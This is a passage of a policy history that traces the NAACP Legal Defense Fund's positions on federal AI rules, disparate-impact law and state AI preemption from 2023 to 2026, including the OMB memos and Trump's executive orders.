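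OMB also changed the rule on disparities that an agency could not fix. The draft had advised agencies not to use a tool in that situation. The final version required them to stop using it for decisions, but only if they could not adequately reduce a risk of *unlawful* discrimination. That limit is hard to reconcile with LDF's view that existing law should be only a minimum. The less discriminatory alternatives that LDF wanted would have helped to address disparities that are not unlawful.

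OMB also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI, although LDF had asked for a broader one. A system's output now had to be "a principal basis" for a decision about "a specific individual or entity", whereas the draft had included effects on communities. Crime forecasting stayed on the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, and OMB added gunshot detection. But a Chief AI Officer could now argue that a tool that predicts crime by neighborhood does not meet the definition, because sending patrols to a neighborhood is not a decision about a specific person.

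Some commenters asked OMB to prohibit predictive policing, as LDF staff had urged Biden to do that summer. LDF's comment did not repeat the demand. OMB refused to prohibit any use of AI, saying agencies were already supposed to give up AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The memo also gave the public no enforceable rights, and OMB would not commit in advance to penalties, such as budget cuts, for agencies that ignored the memo.

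### The joint priorities

LDF and eight other groups, including the ACLU, the Brennan Center for Justice and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, issued an undated summary of the changes they wanted, apparently in early 2024. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* shows which group's comment contained each request.

Eight of the nine groups had asked for clearer or tighter rules on waivers. Four had asked OMB to extend its rules to federally funded programs, and three had wanted agencies to justify using AI instead of a non-AI alternative. OMB did not say which commenters persuaded it, so nobody can fairly credit LDF with the new waiver rules or the language on alternatives. Only LDF and Upturn are listed as requesting civil rights expertise, and OMB turned that request down.

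The joint list asked for less than LDF's comment did on less discriminatory models. The groups asked OMB only to "consider mandating" a search for such models, and they left out LDF's position that agencies should accept some loss of performance. But they also requested a ban on several uses of AI, including facial recognition that compares one face with many, which LDF's comment did not. The Center for Democracy & Technology attributed the request for a ban to the comment of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another member of the group.

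When the final memo came out, Cody Venzke of the ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step", and said that harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments remained "largely unchecked". This was the ACLU's judgment, and LDF may not have shared it.

### The case against uniform rules

LDF mostly wanted stricter rules. A letter from Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with government agencies, warned that the draft was already too strict in places. Its signatories, who wrote in their individual capacity, included a former justice of the California Supreme Court and a former U.S. deputy chief technology officer. They supported testing AI in realistic conditions and appointing Chief AI Officers. But they objected to applying one set of procedures to every program that provides "government benefits or services", a phrase they thought could cover campsite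 permits and the price of mailing a package.

They pointed out that the Postal Service began using machines to read digits in 1965, and said it would be absurd to let people opt out. The Internal Revenue Service was still entering numbers from paper returns by hand, which had contributed to a backlog of 10.2 million returns. Delay also hurts people who depend on benefits. According to Stanford RegLab, states paid 97 percent of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic and less than 60 percent when applications surged. If extra procedures keep a useful tool out of such a system, much of the harm falls on poor applicants.

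The letter's best argument is that a new tool should be compared with existing practice. Suppose caseworkers wrongly deny benefits to 12 percent of eligible Black applicants and 6 percent of eligible white applicants, while a new tool wrongly denies 5 percent and 3 percent. Under the draft, an agency that could not adequately mitigate the remaining disparity should not use the tool. It would be left with caseworkers who make more mistakes and have a wider racial gap. Stanford RegLab proposed allowing a tool that reduced disparities relative to the existing process.

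LDF's more specific requests do not count against using the tool in this example, although its statement that no discrimination is acceptable seems to. The tool is a less discriminatory alternative to the caseworkers, and the comparison with human decisions that LDF proposed would have produced the figures to show this. LDF would presumably have wanted the agency to keep looking for a version with a smaller gap. Young accepted the logic of the comparison in one place, by letting officers waive the right to opt out if the human alternative would be less fair.

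The signatories had also suggested limiting the rights category to AI that served as "the principal basis" for a decision, and OMB chose similar wording. That change helps with mail sorting, but it also applies to police. An agency could argue that a facial match was only a lead, not the principal basis for an arrest. OMB separately narrowed the benefits entry to "critical" services, which would have dealt with the campsite permits without loosening the rules for anyone else. The concern about uniform procedures is persuasive for clerical tools but much weaker for the police, housing and credit systems that worried LDF most.

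In their comments, LDF and Stanford RegLab also made opposite predictions about Chief AI Officers. LDF feared that they would grant waivers too freely. RegLab expected them to be too cautious to exempt even harmless tools, because an official who waives a requirement risks scrutiny or sanctions. Both could be right in different agencies, since benefits offices may be reluctant to take risks and law enforcement agencies may be reluctant to give up tools they rely on. There was little time to test either prediction, because OMB moved the compliance deadline to December 1, 2024, after many commenters called the original date too soon, and then rescinded and replaced the memo in 2025 under President Trump.

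## Innovation plans, revocation and state AI laws, 2024–2025

OMB's 2024 memo governed only federal agencies, so new national rules for private lenders, landlords and employers would mostly have to come from Congress. Seven weeks after OMB finished the memo, a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI legislation, and LDF was disappointed with it. LDF found a House report that December more encouraging, but President Trump took office five weeks later and began to reverse the Biden policies that LDF had tried to strengthen.

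### Two reports from Congress

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues released *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on May 15, 2024, after holding nine forums with more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society. Their roadmap affirmed that civil rights and consumer protection laws apply to AI, according to the National Association of Counties' *U.S. Senate releases roadmap on artificial intelligence*. It also proposed $32 billion for AI research and development. On discrimination, though, the senators wrote that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". In a response included in Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024), the law professor Spencer Overton counted only three uses of "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix.

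LDF expressed disappointment in a press release. It later summarized its request to the Senate as a call to "better incorporate legal safeguards against algorithmic bias". Other civil rights groups published longer criticisms, but these are not evidence of LDF's reasoning. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticized the plan from the opposite direction. He told Miller and Hendrix that parts of it dealt with "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks" and that the senators should concentrate on preserving innovation.

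LDF responded more warmly to the House's bipartisan task force. In *LDF Encouraged by House Efforts to Acknowledge and Address Bias in AI* (2024), its policy director, Demetria McCain, welcomed the task force's recognition that AI can perpetuate bias, "including when used by law enforcement", and its view that regulators should use their existing powers. The task force had also highlighted the Blueprint.

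The main difference was that the senators attributed the concern about bias to "some", while the House task force accepted that bias was real. By LDF's account, the task force also recognized that AI can worsen existing discrimination "even when it is accurate". That second point gives legislators a reason to restrict some uses of AI instead of only asking for better models. LDF staff had made the same argument about predictive policing.

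Neither report changed the law. McCain hoped the House report would be a "catalyst", and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called for legislation to follow immediately in *Lawyers Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*. The weakness of relying on existing powers was that regulators had to be willing to use them.

### The sequence in 2025

| Date | Federal action | Main effect | LDF's response |
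|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | Ended Biden's AI order | No separate statement found |
| January 23 | Executive Order 14179 | Began a review of actions taken under Biden's order | Unclear |
| April 3 | OMB memo M-25-21 | Replaced M-24-10 | Unclear |
| April 23 | Executive Order 14281 | Directed agencies away from disparate-impact enforcement | Joint explainer; no separate statement found |
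| July 23 | AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14319 | Promoted AI development and set conditions for buying language models | Unclear |
| December 11 | Executive Order 14365 | Directed challenges to state AI laws | Statement by LDF's president in a coalition release |

The Blueprint does not appear in the table because it was never an executive order.

The day after the revocation, the Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Condemns Trump's First Round of Executive Orders and Forecasts Legal Action* (2025) attacked orders on voting rights, police reform, birthright citizenship and diversity programs but did not mention AI. In it, LDF's president, Janai Nelson, said that a president "cannot make law", a point she later applied to AI.

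Trump set out his own AI policy on January 23 in an order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the goal and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported that Trump told his advisers to look for any action under Biden's order that might "present obstacles" to the new policy. He also told OMB to revise M-24-10, which had remained in effect after Biden's order was revoked.

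### The replacement for OMB's memo

In a March 6 letter to OMB, the ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), thirteen organizations tried to save the memo's safeguards. LDF did not sign, though the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, whose board includes Nelson, did. It is unclear whether LDF joined any coalition comments to the White House science office, which was collecting views for the action plan.

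The signatories made their case mostly in terms the new administration might accept. They pointed out that Trump had ordered agencies in 2020 to use AI only where its benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", and that he had created the first inventories of agencies' AI. Congress had since made the inventories mandatory, and had also required OMB to give guidance on finding and reducing discriminatory effects. The signatories added that harmful AI wastes taxpayers' money.

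OMB kept much of the old system despite the revocation. Its new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test such systems before use, write impact assessments that considered civil rights, monitor results, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and Chief AI Officers could still grant waivers.

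But OMB dropped the specific duties to check for disparities between groups and mitigate algorithmic discrimination, along with the duty to notify people whom AI had harmed and the right to opt out. An agency that used a model to score farm loan applications would still have to show that it worked, but the memo would no longer expressly require the agency to check whether the model wrongly rejected Black farmers more often than white farmers. A rejected farmer could appeal, but might not know that a model was involved in the decision.

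LDF had asked in 2023 for the discrimination tests to cover safety systems too. OMB instead put both kinds of system under one set of requirements that omitted those tests.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Trump's order of April 23 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argued that the theory treats unequal outcomes as unlawful discrimination even where nobody intended to discriminate. It said the theory violates equal treatment by forcing organizations "to rebalance outcomes along racial lines". The order itself, as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), claims that businesses must "engage in racial balancing"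 to avoid crippling liability.

This worry has some basis, because an employer that fears a lawsuit may find it easier to adjust the racial makeup of its hires than to defend its hiring test. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost all the top scorers were white and none were Black, and it said it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed, since it had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that disparate-impact law might itself be unconstitutional because it makes employers act on racial outcomes.

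The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, part of a paper on disparate impact and AI, gives the most detailed reply. An uneven result does not prove a violation, because the disparity must be substantial and the company can still justify the practice. The federal employment statute also bans quotas. In 2015, six years after *Ricci*, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Justice Anthony Kennedy explained that limits on the doctrine avoid "serious constitutional questions".

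The reply is clearly a more accurate description of current law than the order's account. It is less conclusive about future law, because Kennedy's reasoning avoided Scalia's constitutional question and a later Court could take it up.

Software sharpens the disagreement. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models. Both approve 50 percent of white applicants, but the first approves 43 percent of Black applicants and the second 47 percent. If the lender chooses the second because its gap is smaller, race has influenced the choice, but the model itself doesn't use race and applies the same rule to everyone. The Leadership Conference relies on this distinction between a race-conscious purpose and a race-neutral rule.

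Choosing a model before using it also differs from what New Haven did, because the lender doesn't take away a result that an applicant has already earned. LDF's 2023 proposal that agencies accept slightly worse performance in exchange for a smaller disparity is a harder case. An agency that did so would give up some accuracy because of race. It could still avoid treating any individual differently by race, but a court sympathetic to Scalia's view would probably find this more troubling than a choice between equally accurate models.

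LDF's only recorded position on the order is in a joint document, Democracy Forward's explainer *Disparate Impact Civil Rights Claims*, on which LDF collaborated with three other organizations. The explainer calls disparate impact claims a "crucial tool" and predicts that the order will leave fewer people able to get living-wage jobs or affordable homes.

### What the April order changed

Trump's executive order mostly affected federal enforcement. It told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to reconsider existing settlements that rested on the theory. An executive order could not repeal civil rights statutes, so people who believe an algorithm has unlawfully denied them a job or a home can still bring disparate-impact claims, as can state attorneys general.

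The loss is greater under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private citizens cannot enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, so only the government can. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations without first inviting public comment. If a police department used a federal grant to buy a predictive system that disproportionately harmed Black neighborhoods, residents would need evidence of intentional discrimination to sue under Title VI, and the Justice Department could no longer enforce disparate-impact rules of its own.

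In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the two statutes that LDF had invoked against Upstart. According to The Leadership Conference, agencies had also taken down guidance on algorithms in hiring and on tenant screening early in Trump's term. Biden's 2023 order had required guidance on tenant screening.

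### "Woke AI"

The administration's action plan, published on July 23, aimed to speed up AI development by removing regulation and building infrastructure. It also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. The same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits agencies to buying language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, in its images.

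That is a failure of accuracy, but it has little to do with a model that rejects qualified tenants. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025) replied that "there is no such thing as woke AI" and that the useful distinction was between AI that discriminates and AI that works. Her organization later warned that the order might force vendors to build discriminatory systems by preventing them from correcting known biases. That could happen with chatbots. But because the order concerns language models, it would not directly stop a lender from testing an ordinary credit model.

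### State laws and the ten-year moratorium

As federal protections weakened, state laws became more important. The House passed a budget bill on May 22, 2025 that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. A Senate committee revised the provision on June 5 to make states choose between regulating AI and receiving certain broadband funds.

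LDF and, separately, the NAACP signed a letter from The Leadership Conference urging senators to remove the moratorium entirely. The signatories warned that the moratorium could block laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that required accuracy standards or independent testing for facial recognition. They also thought it might obstruct general civil rights laws when a company used computers to discriminate, because it covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

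Supporters of preemption tried again that fall through the annual defense bill. LDF is not listed among the many signatories of Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The letter called the administration's position inconsistent because OMB required federal agencies to manage the risks of high-impact AI in areas such as employment and lending, while preemption would invalidate state protections against similar systems.

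Companies have a reasonable case for one national standard, since a small developer may struggle to follow dozens of different state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta all favored national rules. Dozens of state attorneys general, led by officials from New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, replied that Congress had not yet written any national rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Civil rights groups also wanted federal rules. They mainly objected to blocking state laws before federal protections existed, and they generally wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

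### The December order and Nelson's response

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11 (The Leadership Conference, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a legislative proposal.

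Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law it singled out as a possible source of false outputs. Trump argued that the law might force AI models "to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal rules against deceiving consumers override state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs".

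In *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights*, Frazier (2025) responded for the Lawyers' Committee that most of the disputed outputs are predictions. Nobody can know whether a prediction that a tenant will default is true until the tenant pays or defaults. She also noted that Colorado's law required developers to take "reasonable care" against discrimination but did not require them to change outputs.

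Her second point is stronger. A single prediction may be neither true nor false when a model makes it, but predictions can still be more or less accurate. If a model gives each of 100 borrowers a 20 percent chance of default, the lender can later check whether about 20 defaulted. Requiring the lender to report 10 percent for some of them would make its forecasts less accurate, but Colorado's law did not require this. A lender could take reasonable care without deceiving anyone by testing several models and choosing an accurate one with a smaller racial gap.

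Nelson responded in a joint release, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) dates to December 12. She called sacrificing civil rights protections to promote AI "deeply misguided and potentially unlawful". She said these technologies can further discrimination against Black people in employment, housing, public safety and education, and that Trump "cannot circumvent state laws" by executive order. Her statement is LDF's clearest on AI from 2025. The release also quotes other leaders, including the NAACP's president, Derrick Johnson, who make their own arguments.

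"Potentially unlawful" was a sensible choice of words. In the jointly signed part of the release, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published, Nelson and seven other leaders argued that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, and that Trump implicitly recognized this by asking for legislation. This account of preemption is slightly too narrow, since agencies can sometimes preempt state law under powers Congress has given them, and the Constitution itself limits how states regulate interstate commerce. But a president cannot cancel a state law simply by disapproving of it. The order did not purport to cancel any directly, but told officials to look for grounds on which courts might do so.

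The administration's grounds for preempting state AI laws look weak. The Leadership Conference cites the corporate law firm Gibson Dunn, which thought the Justice Department's arguments for preemption would probably fail and the planned FTC action would not provide a basis for one. But a state might still abandon a sound law to avoid years of litigation or losing broadband money. Nelson's charge that the administration wanted to "line the pockets of tech companies" is harder to assess, because the order would help those companies whatever the administration's motive.

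The joint release misidentifies the December order as Executive Order 14179, the number of January's order. The correct number is 14365.

LDF had also brought more technical expertise into its leadership that fall by adding Joy Buolamwini to its board, as People of Color in Tech's *Researcher Who Exposed Big Tech's AI Bias Joins Civil Rights Law Organization* (2025) reported in November. Her research on commercial systems that classify gender from photographs found error rates of up to 35 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

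### Developments in 2026

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. By June, the order was still in effect, but its implementation was behind schedule. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reported that the department was the only agency to meet the order's March 11 deadline. OMB's M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI.

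Congress continued to debate preemption. In June, more than 130 groups opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they said would stop states from regulating AI, according to MLex's *Consumer groups warn against US Congress killing state AI enforcement* (2026). On July 16, The Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies sent a letter asking a commission of House Democrats to write disparate-impact liability for AI into law and to reject preemption. Nelson's name appears in the letterhead because she is a director of the coalition, but LDF did not sign the letter. LDF also did not sign the coalition's August statement, *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, which criticized a Senate committee for advancing technology bills without civil rights protections. A search found no LDF position on AI from 2026.
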